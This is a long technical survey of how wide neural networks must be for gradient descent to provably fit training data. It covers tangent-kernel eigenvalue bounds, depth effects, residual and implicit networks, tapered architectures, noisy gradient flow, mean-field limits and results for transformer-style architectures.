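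Together with Du and Hu's theorem, this shows that the required width for linear networks with Gaussian initialization grows like $L$, up to factors smaller than any power of $L$. The result applies to ordinary gradient descent on a plain stack of layers. Du and Hu suggest that adaptive step sizes and skip connections might avoid the problem.

### The depth-to-width ratio

The ratio $L/m$ also controls how random the tangent kernel is at the start. The output weights' contribution to a diagonal entry $K(x,x)$ is the squared length of the last hidden layer's outputs, up to a constant. In a ReLU network under He's scheme, each layer multiplies this squared length by a random factor with mean 1 and variance $5/m$. The factors are independent, so the variance after $L$ layers, relative to the squared mean, is

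$$\left(1+\frac5m\right)^L-1\ \approx\ e^{5L/m}-1.$$

For a linear network the 5 becomes a 2, because ReLU adds randomness through which neurons are active.

| L/m | Relative variance, linear | Relative variance, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 11 |
| 1 | 6.4 | 147 |

A network with 10 layers of width 1,000 is in the first row, so its kernel is close to the infinite-width limit in this respect. If width and depth grow together at a fixed ratio, the randomness never disappears. Boris Hanin and Mihai Nica proved in 2020 that the whole kernel stays random in this case, a result summarized in *MLPs at the EOC* (Terjék and González-Sánchez, 2025). The usual infinite-width theory avoids this by fixing the depth before taking the width to infinity.

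The widths in the ReLU theorems above are so much larger than $L$ that the ratio of depth to width is practically zero. The factor $L^{12}$ must therefore come from other steps in those proofs, mainly the treatment of the ReLU's kink at zero.

If the layers have different widths $m_k$, the sum of all the $1/m_k$ replaces $L/m$. Terjék and González-Sánchez let the width grow quadratically from layer to layer, with $m_k=k^2m$, which keeps the sum below $1.65/m$ at any depth. For networks with one output, they prove that the kernel matrix divided by $n$ differs from its limit by at most about $L/\sqrt m$, up to logarithms, with probability $1-O(1/m)$. The kernel sums contributions from the layers, none of which vanishes or blows up, so it also grows with $L$, and the relative error hardly depends on depth. They argue that quadratic growth is both necessary and sufficient to approximate the limit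 accurately. They report that an earlier result by Xu and Zhu, for ReLU layers of equal width, needed a width of order $e^{(L-1)^2}$.

The bound doesn't require the width to exceed the number of examples $n$, but it doesn't guarantee that a network narrower than $n$ has a usable kernel. The diagonal entries of the divided matrix are of order $L/n$, so its smallest eigenvalue is at most of that order. An error of $L/\sqrt m$ is smaller than this only if $m$ is above order $n^2$, and the last hidden layer then has about $L^2n^2$ neurons. Banerjee and colleagues obtained a positive eigenvalue with about $n\log n$ neurons because they needed only a one-sided bound.

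Terjék and González-Sánchez also find that the kernel is less random with the absolute value $|z|$ as activation than with ReLU. This matches the calculation above, since the absolute value keeps every neuron active and lowers the variance per layer from $5/m$ back to $2/m$. All of these results are about the kernel at initialization, not during training.

### Residual networks

A residual network adds each layer's result to its input instead of replacing the input. Du and colleagues study the version

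$$h_l=h_{l-1}+\frac{c}{L\sqrt m}\,\sigma(W_lh_{l-1}),$$

where $c$ is a constant below 1. An error now grows by a factor of at most $1+C/L$ per layer, and $(1+C/L)^L$ never exceeds $e^C$. With $C=1$ this is 2.7 at any depth, while doubling at each of 100 layers would give $10^{30}$.

For this network they prove convergence with smooth activations and a width polynomial in $n$ and $L$, which they give as $n^4L^2$. This width grows with depth even though the theorem's formula has $L^6$ in a denominator, because the part of the kernel it uses, which belongs to the last residual layer, contains a factor of $1/L^2$ from that layer's scaling. Writing $\lambda=\lambda'/L^2$ turns $n^4/(\lambda^4L^6)$ into $n^4L^2/\lambda'^4$. Another term in the condition becomes $n^2L^4/\lambda'^2$, apart from a logarithm, and can be larger when the network has more layers than there are training examples.

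Writing out $\lambda$ also changes the training time. The paper compares its $n^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps favourably with other results, but the theorem's step size and rate give about $n^2L^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps.

Du and colleagues present the polynomial width as an advantage of residual networks over plain ones. For ReLU, Allen-Zhu and colleagues reject the claim that this advantage is exponential, because their own theorem is polynomial in $L$ for both kinds. The polynomial width is also due in large part to the factor $1/L$. Without it, the error bound would be $(1+C)^L$, which is exponential, even with skip connections. But skip connections make the factor possible, because a plain network scaled down in this way would lose its signal. According to Du and colleagues, practitioners get a similar effect by starting the residual branches with small weights.

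The factor also limits the effect of depth. Each branch changes the signal by order $1/L$, so the total change from all the branches stays bounded, however many there are. The output weights' part of the kernel has no factor $1/L^2$, so a proof based on it might not need the width to grow with $L$. Du and colleagues say that using all parts of the kernel could give a faster guaranteed convergence rate, but the proof would be much more complicated.

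### Networks of infinite depth

An implicit network, also called a deep equilibrium model, in effect applies the same layer infinitely many times. Its hidden outputs $h$ solve the equation

$$h=\sigma(\gamma Wh+Ux),$$

where $\gamma$ is now a fixed scaling factor, and a final set of output weights turns $h$ into a prediction. If $W$ has Gaussian entries of variance $1/m$, it stretches vectors by at most a factor of about 2. For $\gamma$ below $\frac12$ and a ReLU activation, each application then shrinks differences between signals, so the equation has exactly one solution.

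Under this condition, the total effect of small changes stays bounded even at infinite depth. A change made $k$ applications before the end shrinks by a factor of $(2\gamma)^k$ on its way to the output, and all such changes add up to at most $1/(1-2\gamma)$ times a single one, which is 2 times when $\gamma=\frac14$. Such a network can't amplify small changes the way a deep Gaussian stack can, but its output also depends very little on what happened many applications earlier.

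Whether a width linear in $n$ is enough depends on $\gamma$, as a calculation with the shorter path estimate shows. Suppose gradient flow trains $W$ and the output weights on the squared loss, with initial predictions of order one. Let $A$ be the matrix of hidden outputs on all $n$ examples, with each row of length about $\sqrt m$. For well-spread inputs and $m$ above a constant times $n$, its smallest singular value is also about $\sqrt m$. The weights then travel a distance of order $\sqrt{n/m}$ at most. Since the whole matrix $A$ has a size of about $\sqrt{nm}$, it changes by at most order

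$$\gamma\cdot\sqrt{\frac nm}\cdot\sqrt{nm}=\gamma n.$$

This has to stay below a constant times $\sqrt m$, so the argument needs $m\gtrsim\gamma^2n^2$ as well as $m\gtrsim n$. For a fixed $\gamma$, the required width is quadratic in $n$. The argument gives linear width only if $\gamma$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 examples, that means $\gamma\approx0.01$, ignoring constants. The term $\gamma Wh$ then changes the hidden outputs by only about 2%, so the infinitely deep network is very nearly a two-layer network.

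## Must every layer be wide?

The standard convergence theorems for deep ReLU networks require every hidden layer to be extremely wide, but the kernel argument does not. If the activation is smooth, one layer of about $n$ neurons is enough, and the layers after it can taper to a few dozen neurons each. Even without a layer of width $n$, gradient descent provably fits $n$ random inputs when the last two hidden layers have about $\sqrt n$ neurons each, up to logarithmic factors. Both results rely on special starting weights. Under standard initialization, the proven width for the single wide layer is of order $n^2$, and there is no equivalent of the $\sqrt n$ result.

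Because the layers now differ in width, let $m_l$ be the width of hidden layer $l$.

### One wide layer, then a taper

Nguyen and Mondelli (2020), in *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer*, require only the first hidden layer to have at least $n$ neurons. Widths cannot increase from the second hidden layer to the output, so $m_2\ge m_3\ge\dots$. Gradient descent trains all the layers on the squared loss. The activation's slope must change smoothly and stay between some $s>0$ and 1, as it does for a smoothed leaky ReLU, which keeps a small positive slope for negative inputs.

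The proof needs only the gradient for the second weight matrix, $W_2$. Let $A_1$ be the $n$-by-$m_1$ matrix of the first hidden layer's outputs, with one row per example. Let $D$ be the $n$-by-$m_2$ matrix of error signals, whose row $i$ holds the derivatives of the loss with respect to the inputs of the second-layer neurons on example $i$. By the chain rule, the gradient for $W_2$ is $D^\top A_1$. If the $n$ rows of $A_1$ are linearly independent, this product can vanish only when $D$ does, and

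$$\|D^\top A_1\|_F\ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}(A_1)\,\|D\|_F,$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value.

It remains to show that $D$ is not small while errors remain. Backpropagation computes $D$ from the prediction errors $r$ by multiplying by $W_L^\top,\dots,W_3^\top$ in turn and by the activation slopes in between. Since the layers never widen towards the output, each $W_l^\top$ maps a smaller space into one at least as large. If it has full rank, it sends no nonzero signal to zero. The slopes shrink the signal by at most a factor $s$ per layer, so

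$$\|\nabla\mathcal L\|\ \ge\ \sigma_{\min}(A_1)\,\prod_{l=3}^{L}s\,\sigma_{\min}(W_l)\;\|r\|.$$

Squaring this gives a PL inequality as long as the singular values stay away from zero. The wide first layer distinguishes the $n$ examples, and the later layers can be narrow because they only have to carry the error signal back to $W_2$.

Nguyen and Mondelli show by induction over the training steps that the inequality continues to hold, as in Nguyen's proof for a wide last hidden layer. They choose the starting conditions so that the weights never move far enough to halve any of the singular values.

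The argument fails for ReLU, whose slope can be zero. In a randomly initialized ReLU layer with five neurons and no biases, all five are inactive on a given example with probability $1/32$. The network then outputs zero on that example and passes no error signal back. Nguyen and Mondelli regard this as a more fundamental obstacle than the jump in ReLU's slope.

### Starting weights decide between n and n²

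In a network of three or more layers, a first layer of exactly $n$ neurons is enough if $W_1$ is drawn by LeCun's scheme, $W_2$ is set to zero, and all later weight matrices are large. The network initially outputs zero, and because the later layers magnify the output of $W_2$, $W_2$ has to move only slightly to fit the labels. The signals in the later hidden layers stay so small that a smooth activation is almost linear on them, so training is close to least squares on $W_2$. As with Nguyen's wide last hidden layer, the small width comes with an initialization that leaves little for the other layers to learn.

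If all layers use LeCun's initialization, the inputs are well spread with length $\sqrt d$, and $n\ge d$, the theorem needs $m_1$ of order $n^2$, ignoring the dependence on depth. The later layers must also taper slightly. For a five-layer network with one output and a 1% chance of failure, widths of 169, 81 and 25 after the wide layer satisfy this condition.

The square comes from the bound on how far $W_2$ travels. Its speed is at most about $\|X\|_F\,\|W_1\|\,\|r\|$, where $\|X\|_F=\sqrt{nd}$ and $\|W_1\|$ is about $\sqrt{m_1/d}$. The errors start at about $\sqrt n$ and decay in a time of order $1/m_1$, so the distance is at most about

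$$\sqrt{nd}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{m_1}{d}}\cdot\sqrt n\cdot\frac1{m_1}=\frac{n}{\sqrt{m_1}}.$$

The proof allows $W_2$ to move by at most 1, which requires $m_1\ge n^2$.

The shorter path estimate also improves this, by the same calculation as for two-layer ReLU networks under LeCun's initialization. Once $m_1$ exceeds a large enough multiple of $n$, gradient flow changes $A_1$ too little to reduce its smallest singular value much, and the later weight matrices barely change either. By this count, a first layer of order $n$ neurons is enough under LeCun's initialization at any fixed depth. Nguyen and Mondelli do not claim this, and a full proof would have to handle gradient descent's finite steps.

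### The wide layer can be anywhere

For the kernel at initialization, the wide layer does not have to come first, and ReLU is allowed. Nguyen and colleagues proved this for random inputs, using the way gradients factor in a layered network. The derivative of the output with respect to a single weight is the output of the neuron that the weight leaves, times the sensitivity of the network's output to the input of the neuron it enters. If $h_k(x)$ is the vector of outputs of layer $k$ and $b_{k+1}(x)$ the vector of sensitivities in the next layer, then

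$$K_{ij}=\sum_{k=0}^{L-1}\big(h_k(x_i)\cdot h_k(x_j)\big)\,\big(b_{k+1}(x_i)\cdot b_{k+1}(x_j)\big),$$

with $h_0(x)=x$, and with 1 in place of the second factor in the last term.

Each term of the kernel is an entrywise product of two matrices without negative eigenvalues. By an inequality of Schur, the smallest eigenvalue of such a product is at least the smallest eigenvalue of one matrix times the smallest diagonal entry of the other. So the kernel is well conditioned if the outputs of one layer are well conditioned and the network's output is reasonably sensitive to the next layer on every example. A layer of order $n\log^2 n$ neurons achieves this anywhere in the network. The widths of the other layers need only grow like a power of $\log n$ and can rise and fall freely, except that there can't be a severe bottleneck before the wide layer.

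Comparing the whole kernel with its infinite-width limit requires much wider layers. Nguyen and colleagues calculate from an earlier convergence rate that this method would need on the order of $n^4$ neurons in every layer.

Their bounds are also tight. If the wide layer is the widest in the network, the smallest eigenvalue is of the same order as that layer's width under He's or LeCun's initialization. They checked this on three-layer networks with a first hidden layer of $8n$ neurons, averaging over 50 random trials. The smallest eigenvalue grew linearly with $n$, as predicted.

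The result does not cover training, during which ReLU gradients can change abruptly. Nguyen's theorem covers training when the wide layer is the last hidden one, but Nguyen and colleagues left open whether training converges when the wide layer is in an arbitrary position.

Karhadkar and colleagues don't assume that the inputs are random. Their inputs can be any points on a sphere that are at least $\delta$ away from each other and from the points directly opposite each other. The first hidden layer needs about $nd^3/\delta^4$ neurons, and each later layer can't be wider than the one before it. For random points on a sphere in three dimensions, the closest pair is about $1/n$ apart, so the first hidden layer needs about $n^5$ neurons.

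### How two narrow layers can replace a wide one

A layer with fewer than $n$ neurons cannot give $n$ linearly independent output vectors, so the matrix of their inner products has a zero eigenvalue. Schur's inequality then gives a lower bound of only zero, but the entrywise product of two singular matrices can still be nonsingular.

Suppose three examples have outputs $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ in a layer of width 2, and their sensitivities in the next layer happen to be the same vectors. The third vector is the sum of the other two, so each matrix of inner products is singular. The gradient for the weights between the layers, however, contains all the products of one output and one sensitivity. For the three examples, these lists are

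$$(1,0,0,0),\quad(0,0,0,1),\quad(1,1,1,1),$$

which are linearly independent. Such a list is called the Kronecker product of the two vectors. With layers of width $m_{L-2}$ and $m_{L-1}$, it has $m_{L-2}m_{L-1}$ entries, one for each weight between them, so $\sqrt n$ neurons per layer leave just enough room for $n$ independent gradients.

Bombari and colleagues proved that random networks make use of this room. Their activation is smooth and nonlinear. The inputs are independent draws from a distribution such as a Gaussian or the uniform distribution on a sphere, with length about $\sqrt d$. The hidden weights follow He's or LeCun's scheme, and the output weights have a variance of order one. No hidden layer may exceed the one before it, or the input dimension in the case of the first, by more than a constant factor. If $m_{L-2}m_{L-1}$ grows faster than $n\log^8 n$, and $m_{L-1}$ at least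 as fast as some small power of $n$, then with high probability

$$c\,m_{L-2}\,m_{L-1}\ \le\ \lambda_{\min}(K)\ \le\ C\,d\,m_{L-1}.$$

The two sides match when $m_{L-2}$ is of order $d$. The number of weights between the two layers is then close to $n$, the smallest number of parameters for which this kernel can be nonsingular.

Their eigenvalue experiment used three-layer sigmoid networks with Gaussian inputs and $d=m_1=m_2$. For each of three sample sizes, the smallest eigenvalue grew linearly with $d^2$ over 10 repetitions, in agreement with both bounds.

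A nonsingular kernel also implies, without any training, that weights fitting the data exist. Some direction $v$ in weight space satisfies $Jv=y$, so the change in the outputs from $\theta$ to $\theta+hv$, divided by $h$, tends to the labels as $h$ shrinks. A network with twice as many neurons per hidden layer can compute this quotient, so it can fit any labels as closely as desired.

### Where the eighth power of the logarithm comes from

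The proof keeps only the gradients for the weights between the last two hidden layers. Once the weights are fixed, these gradients are independent random vectors, one per example, but they share a large common part, in the way that sigmoid outputs are all positive. An example's outputs can be split into $\bar u+\tilde u$ and its sensitivities into $\bar v+\tilde v$, where the bars mark averages over the data. The gradient is then a sum of four Kronecker products, and only $\tilde u\otimes\tilde v$ varies in enough directions to separate $n$ examples.

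Bombari and colleagues therefore subtract the averages of the outputs and sensitivities, and then the average of the remaining product. They subtract the first two averages together because some large negative terms cancel only when both are removed at once. Any resulting increase in the smallest eigenvalue is negligible compared with $P=m_{L-2}m_{L-1}$, so a lower bound of order $P$ for the centred gradients carries over to the original ones.

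What remains are $n$ independent vectors with mean zero and squared length of order $P$. If they were exactly perpendicular, the smallest eigenvalue would be the smallest of these squared lengths. The bound on the loss from their overlaps is of order

$$\log^2(m_{L-1})\;n^{1/4}\,P^{3/4}.$$

This is much smaller than $P$ only if $P/n$ is much larger than $(\log^2 m_{L-1})^4$, which is where the $\log^8 n$ comes from.

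For a realistic data set with $n=50{,}000$, the factor $\log^8 n$ is about $1.9\times10^8$. With constants set to one, two equally wide layers would then need about three million neurons each, and $\sqrt{n\log^8 n}$ falls below $n$ only when $n$ exceeds about $2\times10^{11}$. The theorem describes how the required width grows as $n$ becomes very large, but for any ordinary data set, a single layer of width $n$ requires fewer neurons.

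Karhadkar and colleagues point out that the input dimension $d$ must also satisfy $d^2 > n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, because neither of the last two hidden layers can be much wider than the input. Bombari and colleagues note that MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet all have fewer than $d^2$ examples. However, the condition also includes a factor of $\log^8 n$, and if that factor is applied in full, none of the three datasets meets it.

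### Training at a width of about √n

Bombari and colleagues turn the kernel bound into a theorem about gradient descent by changing the starting weights. They pair the neurons of the last hidden layer so that the output is exactly zero at the start, and they make the output weights $d^{3/2}n$ times as large. Under the same conditions on data, activation and widths, gradient descent on all layers then brings the squared loss to zero exponentially fast. With the largest permitted step size and widths of order $d$, this takes about $n\log(1/\varepsilon)$ steps.

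The result comes mostly from the enlarged weights, which act like a large output scale $\kappa$ in two-layer networks. With $n=10{,}000$ and $d=100$, the factor $d^{3/2}n$ is ten million. All the weights together then move a distance of at most order $10^{-7}$, so training stays very close to the linear model defined by the starting gradients.

The proof's estimates allow a smaller factor, of order $n^{3/2}/\sqrt d$, if all the widths are about $d$. In the example, this is $10^5$. For gradient flow, the shorter path estimate lowers it to $n/\sqrt d$, or 1,000. Neither calculation covers output weights of ordinary size.

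An experiment in the same paper suggests that training does not need the enlargement. Bombari and colleagues trained four-layer ReLU networks with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. The inputs and targets were Gaussian noise, all three hidden layers were as wide as the input dimension, and the starting weights had neither the pairing nor the extra factor. Averaged over 10 trials, the final loss dropped from about 1 to 0 once the widths reached the order of $\sqrt n$. This is evidence about what networks can do, but it does not test the theorem, which covers neither ReLU nor Adam. The output weights had variance one, so the initial output was still larger than under LeCun's scheme.

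### These results assume a fixed depth

The widths above describe growth in $n$ while $L$ stays constant. Depth enters each result differently, and sometimes the theorem leaves its effect unspecified.

| Result | Effect of depth |
|---|---|
| Nguyen and Mondelli, LeCun's initialization | first layer grows by a factor $2^{O(L)}$ |
| Nguyen and Mondelli, special start | larger starting weights, no extra neurons |
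| Nguyen and colleagues, one wide layer | constants depend on $L$ in an unstated way |
| Karhadkar and colleagues | last hidden layer needs about $2^L\log n$ neurons |
| Bombari and colleagues | constants depend on $L$ in an unstated way |

The factor $2^{O(L)}$ can hide a very large base. Nguyen and Mondelli's starting condition contains the term $(6/s^2)^L$, and the required width grows with the square of this term. If the smallest slope $s$ of the activation is 0.1, each additional layer multiplies the required first-layer width by at least 360,000.

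The theorem of Karhadkar and colleagues assumes that widths never increase from one hidden layer to the next, so the minimum width of the last hidden layer applies to all of them. At $n=50{,}000$, $2^L$ exceeds $n$ when the network has 16 or more layers, and every hidden layer must then be wider than $n$. This exponential factor is probably avoidable, like the $2^L$ in the crude stretching bound, which Allen-Zhu and colleagues replaced with $\sqrt L$.

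Bombari and colleagues also work through the layers by induction, multiplying their bounds at each layer by the activation's steepest slope and the norm of the weight matrix. Constants obtained this way usually grow exponentially with $L$. In the infinite-width limit, by contrast, depth does not push the kernel's smallest eigenvalue toward zero. Nguyen and colleagues proved a lower bound on this eigenvalue that does not depend on $L$ and an upper bound that grows only in proportion to $L$.

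## What can be proved when the weights move far?

Almost every width condition so far keeps the weights close to their random start, where a network learns few new features. The theorems that drop this restriction guarantee less. Adding noise to gradient flow lets the weights move any distance, but the noise keeps the expected loss above a positive floor. Under a different scaling of the network, training at infinite width reaches a global minimum if it converges. For a broad range of architectures, including transformers, gradient descent provably gets close to a stationary point, but the loss there can still be high.

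### Gradient flow with noise and weight decay

Tsipory and colleagues train all layers of a network with a smooth, bounded activation by the equation

$$d\theta=-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta)\,dt-\frac1\beta\Lambda\theta\,dt+\sqrt{\frac2\beta}\;dB,$$

where $\mathcal L=\frac1{2n}\|r\|^2$ is now the average squared loss per example. The middle term is weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero, and $dB$ is Gaussian noise of equal strength for every weight. A larger $\beta$ means less noise (in physics, $\beta$ is the inverse temperature). The matrix $\Lambda$ is diagonal and holds one over the starting variance of each weight.

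With this $\Lambda$, weight decay and noise balance exactly, so without training data the weights would keep changing but their distribution would remain the initial Gaussian. With data, their distribution tends to the initial Gaussian density multiplied by $e^{-\beta\mathcal L}$ and normalized.

### Carrying the kernel bound to later times

The proof needs the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel matrix to stay large. Since the weights may move far, it controls their distribution instead of their distance from the start. A version of the second law of thermodynamics states that the divergence between the current distribution and the long-run one never increases. The long-run distribution differs from the initial one only by the factor $e^{-\beta\mathcal L}$, which limits how far the current distribution can stray from the initial one. For any non-negative function $\varphi$ of the weights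 and any $\alpha>1$, this gives

$$\mathbb E_t[\varphi]\ \le\ \Big(\mathbb E_0\big[e^{2(\alpha-1)\beta\mathcal L}\big]\Big)^{\frac1{2\alpha}}\Big(\mathbb E_0\big[\varphi^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}}\big]\Big)^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}},$$

where $\mathbb E_t$ is the average over the weights at time $t$. Everything on the right refers to the start of training.

Let $\varphi$ be 1 when the kernel is badly conditioned and 0 otherwise. The initial loss is of order one, so the first factor stays bounded if $\alpha-1$ is of order $1/\beta$. The second factor is then roughly the initial probability of a bad kernel raised to the power $1/\beta$. With $\beta=1000$, and ignoring constants, if the initial probability is $10^{-10{,}000}$, the probability at any later time is at most $10^{-10}$.

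This is why their lemma on the kernel at initialization needs an exponentially small failure probability. That probability is about $e^{-m\lambda_1/n}$, apart from constants and logarithms, so at later times it is about $e^{-m\lambda_1/(\beta n)}$. The width must therefore exceed $\beta n/\lambda_1$. The bound applies to each moment separately, so the kernel could still be bad briefly, but it is enough to control the expected loss.

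### The loss floor

For standard initialization, the theorem states that

$$\mathbb E\,\mathcal L(t)\ \le\ \mathcal L_\infty+\big(\mathbb E\,\mathcal L(0)-\mathcal L_\infty\big)\,e^{-c\lambda_1mt/n}.$$

The floor $\mathcal L_\infty$ comes mainly from the noise, which randomly perturbs the weights. This shifts the predictions and raises the average loss at a rate of order $m/\beta$. Gradient flow lowers the loss at a rate of order $(\lambda_1m/n)\,\mathcal L$, so the two rates balance at a loss of about $n/(\beta\lambda_1)$. In deeper networks, the floor rises to about $n^2/\beta$ because of the bound on how the noise interacts with the curvature of the output.

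The table shows the requirements for bringing the floor below $\varepsilon$, with logarithms omitted, $\lambda_1$ treated as constant and $d$ at most of order $n^{3/2}$.

| Network | Floor | β needed | Width needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| two layers, standard initialization | n/β | n/ε | n²/ε |
| deeper, standard initialization | n²/β | n²/ε | n³/ε |
| any fixed depth, weights of order one with a factor 1/√m in each layer | n²/β | n²/ε | n³/ε |

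Tsipory and colleagues quote widths of $n^2$ and $n^3$ for a fixed target loss $\varepsilon$. A tenfold lower loss takes ten times as many neurons, unlike in the near-initialization theorems. A single example with an error of 1 adds $1/(2n)$ to the average loss, so getting the expected loss below that level takes widths of order $n^3$ and $n^4$.

This theorem's guaranteed rate of convergence does not depend on the noise, unlike the rates in most earlier work on noisy training. In 2017 Maxim Raginsky, Alexander Rakhlin and Matus Telgarsky analysed noisy gradient descent on general non-convex losses by showing that the weights approach their long-run distribution. Their rate can shrink exponentially as $\beta$ grows. Their floor is proportional to the number of parameters divided by $\beta$, so a larger network needs less noise (a larger $\beta$), and therefore far more time, to reach the same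 floor.

If the labels are arbitrary, no theorem of this type can allow so much noise that $\beta$ is much smaller than $n$. A 2025 result by Harel and colleagues shows that, under similar assumptions, the gap between the loss on new data and the training loss is at most about $\sqrt{\beta/n}$. If $\beta$ were much smaller than $n$ and the network still fitted random labels, it would also have to predict random labels on new data, which is impossible. Since the kernel argument requires $m$ above $\beta n$, the method cannot give a guarantee for widths below $n^2$.

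### Switching the noise off

For two-layer networks, Tsipory and colleagues also reach zero loss. They stop the noise and the weight decay at a fixed time, of order $n/(\lambda_1m)$ up to logarithms, and continue with plain gradient flow. By then the expected loss is at most twice the floor, so by Markov's inequality the actual loss exceeds $K$ times the floor with probability at most $2/K$. If the loss is low enough at that point, the near-initialization argument for smooth activations applies with the stopping point as the new start. The weights then stay close to the stopping point, which may be far from their initial values.

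With standard initialization, $\beta$ of order $n$ and a width of order $n^2$ are enough if $d$ is well below $\sqrt n$. The failure probability is then roughly $2d/\sqrt n$. This doesn't cover MNIST, where $n = 60{,}000$ and $d = 784$, because $\sqrt n$ is only about 245. For larger $d$, the same calculation gives a width of order $n^{9/5}(Kd)^{2/5}$. For MNIST and a 10% chance of failure, that is about 19 billion neurons, or five times $n^2$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The authors expect the result to extend to deeper networks but have not proved it.

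### How far the features move

The theorem allows the weights to move far but doesn't show that this movement helps. Noise and weight decay replace the hidden weights with fresh random ones after a time of about $\beta/d$, while the loss reaches its floor after a time of about $n/m$. With $\beta=n$ and $m=n^2$, replacing the weights takes $n^2/d$ times as long as reaching the floor. For $n=1000$ and $d=100$, the noise has changed a typical hidden weight by only about 1.4% of its size when the loss reaches its floor. By this estimate, the loss falls while the hidden layer is still near its start, and the theorem newly shows that the loss stays low after the noise has replaced the hidden weights.

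Tsipory and colleagues tested whether training leaves the near-initialization regime in practice. They trained a two-layer tanh network on ten images of handwritten digits with $d=64$, at $\beta=10n$, $50n$ and $100n$ and without noise, using five random seeds. Meeting their width condition, up to constants, required 160,000 neurons. The loss levelled off at values proportional to $1/\beta$, and the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of hidden-layer outputs stayed away from zero, as the theory predicts.

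They measured drift by the cosine distance between the current and initial Jacobians (the matrices of output gradients). With noise, the Jacobian turned substantially away from its initial direction. But noise and weight decay would eventually turn it even without training data, so the drift is not evidence that the network learned useful features. They also trained the network's linearization with the same noise. The two weight vectors ended up almost parallel, with a cosine distance of order $10^{-6}$, as expected if the shared noise caused most of the movement. At the higher noise levels, however, the network reached a lower loss than its linearization, so the linearization does not fully describe the network.

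In a network with three hidden layers of 10,000 neurons, the Jacobian drifted much faster. That could be due to the greater depth, the smaller width or both.

### The mean-field scaling

To make features change at any width, one can divide the output by $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$:

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{r=1}^m a_r\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x).$$

Each neuron now contributes only $1/m$ to the output, so the neurons must move by an amount of order one to fit the labels. With independent random weights of order one, the output scale $\kappa$ is $1/\sqrt m$.

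The output depends only on the distribution $\mu$ of the pairs $(a_r,w_r)$ and is linear in $\mu$. Pooling half the neurons of one network with half the neurons of another averages their predictions, so the squared loss is convex in $\mu$, though not in the weights. In the infinite-width limit, called the mean-field limit, $\mu$ can be a continuous distribution, and gradient descent moves it like a fluid whose particles are neurons.

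Despite convexity, gradient flow might get stuck, because it can only move neurons continuously. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach proved in 2018 that if the initial neurons cover the whole parameter space, any distribution that gradient flow converges to is a global minimum. Their result covers ReLU-type activations and, for networks with a single output, bounded ones such as the sigmoid. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) extends it to activations such as GELU and SiLU, to several outputs under further conditions, and to a single attention layer with infinitely many heads. It also allows Gaussian initialization.

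For the squared loss, the argument starts from the equation for an output weight,

$$\frac{da}{dt}=-g(w),\qquad g(w)=\sum_i r_i\,\sigma(w\cdot x_i),$$

with time suitably scaled. If $g$ were zero for every $w$, convexity would make the current distribution a global minimum. Suppose training settles at a distribution that isn't one. Then $g(w)$ is nonzero for some $w$, and a neuron there whose output weight has the opposite sign keeps growing. The difficult part is to find a region of parameter space where this growth goes on forever even though $w$ moves too. Since the initial distribution covers that region, a positive share of the neurons grows without limit, which contradicts the assumption that the distribution settles.

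Petit and colleagues prove that if the distribution converges, its limit is a global minimum, but they do not prove that it converges or give a rate. A finite network can also have no neurons in the region that the proof relies on.

### Why finite width is hard

Turning a mean-field result into a width condition requires showing that $m$ neurons closely follow the infinite-width limit. Probabilists call this propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means that the neurons stay nearly independent. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (2025) identifies it as one of the main obstacles to transferring guarantees from infinite to finite width.

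A random sample of $m$ neurons starts with an error of about $1/\sqrt m$. In the standard estimate, the error can grow at a rate proportional to its size, so it may reach $e^{Ct}/\sqrt m$ after time $t$. Keeping it below $\varepsilon$ until time $T$ requires $m\ge e^{2CT}/\varepsilon^2$. With $C=1$, training up to $T=10$ takes $5\times10^8/\varepsilon^2$ neurons. For a network of polynomial width, the estimate therefore keeps the error small only for a time logarithmic in the width. The 2025 paper replaces the exponential growth with polynomial growth, but Tsipory and colleagues point out that this requires stability and local convexity assumptions that neural networks need not satisfy.

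A bound that does not grow with time appears in a newer analysis by Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*. They assume that the excess loss $\mathcal L_t$ of the infinite-width network falls fast enough for $\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\mathcal L_t}\,dt$ to be of order $\log d$. If $\mathcal L_t$ falls at least as fast as $t^{-c}$, the squared difference between the finite and infinite networks is at most

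$$\text{poly}(d)\;m^{-\min(1,\,c/6)}$$

at all times. For $c=3$ the exponent is $\frac12$, so a tenfold smaller squared error takes a hundred times as many neurons. A loss that falls like $t^{-6}$ or faster gives the best exponent, 1. The result makes no assumption about the shape of the loss near its minimum, and it extends to finite samples and finite steps. Even so, it only brings the finite network's excess loss below a level that shrinks with width, and someone still has to prove that the infinite-width network trains fast enough.

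Adding noise and weight decay to training also helps here. Mean-field networks of finite width then converge exponentially, and the finite-width error stays of order $1/m$ at all times. But the general estimates of the convergence rate shrink exponentially as $\beta$ grows.

Tsipory and colleagues could not extend their method to the mean-field scaling. Weight decay adds a term of order $n^2/(\beta^2\kappa^4)$ to their loss floor. With $\kappa=1/\sqrt m$ this term is $(nm/\beta)^2$, so $\beta$ has to exceed $nm$ to keep it small. But the kernel argument works only if $m$ exceeds $\beta n$, which contradicts the first condition.

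### Reaching a stationary point

*Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (Wang, 2026) proves a more general theorem for networks built from feedforward, convolutional and attention blocks with skip connections and normalization. The activations must be analytic, which allows GELU, SiLU and tanh but excludes ReLU. From almost any starting weights, gradient descent on the squared loss then reaches weights where the gradient is smaller than a chosen threshold $\epsilon$.

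Only one layer has to be wide. In a transformer, this is the last feedforward block, which must have more than $nd$ hidden neurons, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in each output. Since $nd$ is the total number of values to fit, the required width grows linearly with the size of the task. With 50,000 examples and 768 coordinates per output, the block still needs more than 38.4 million hidden neurons.

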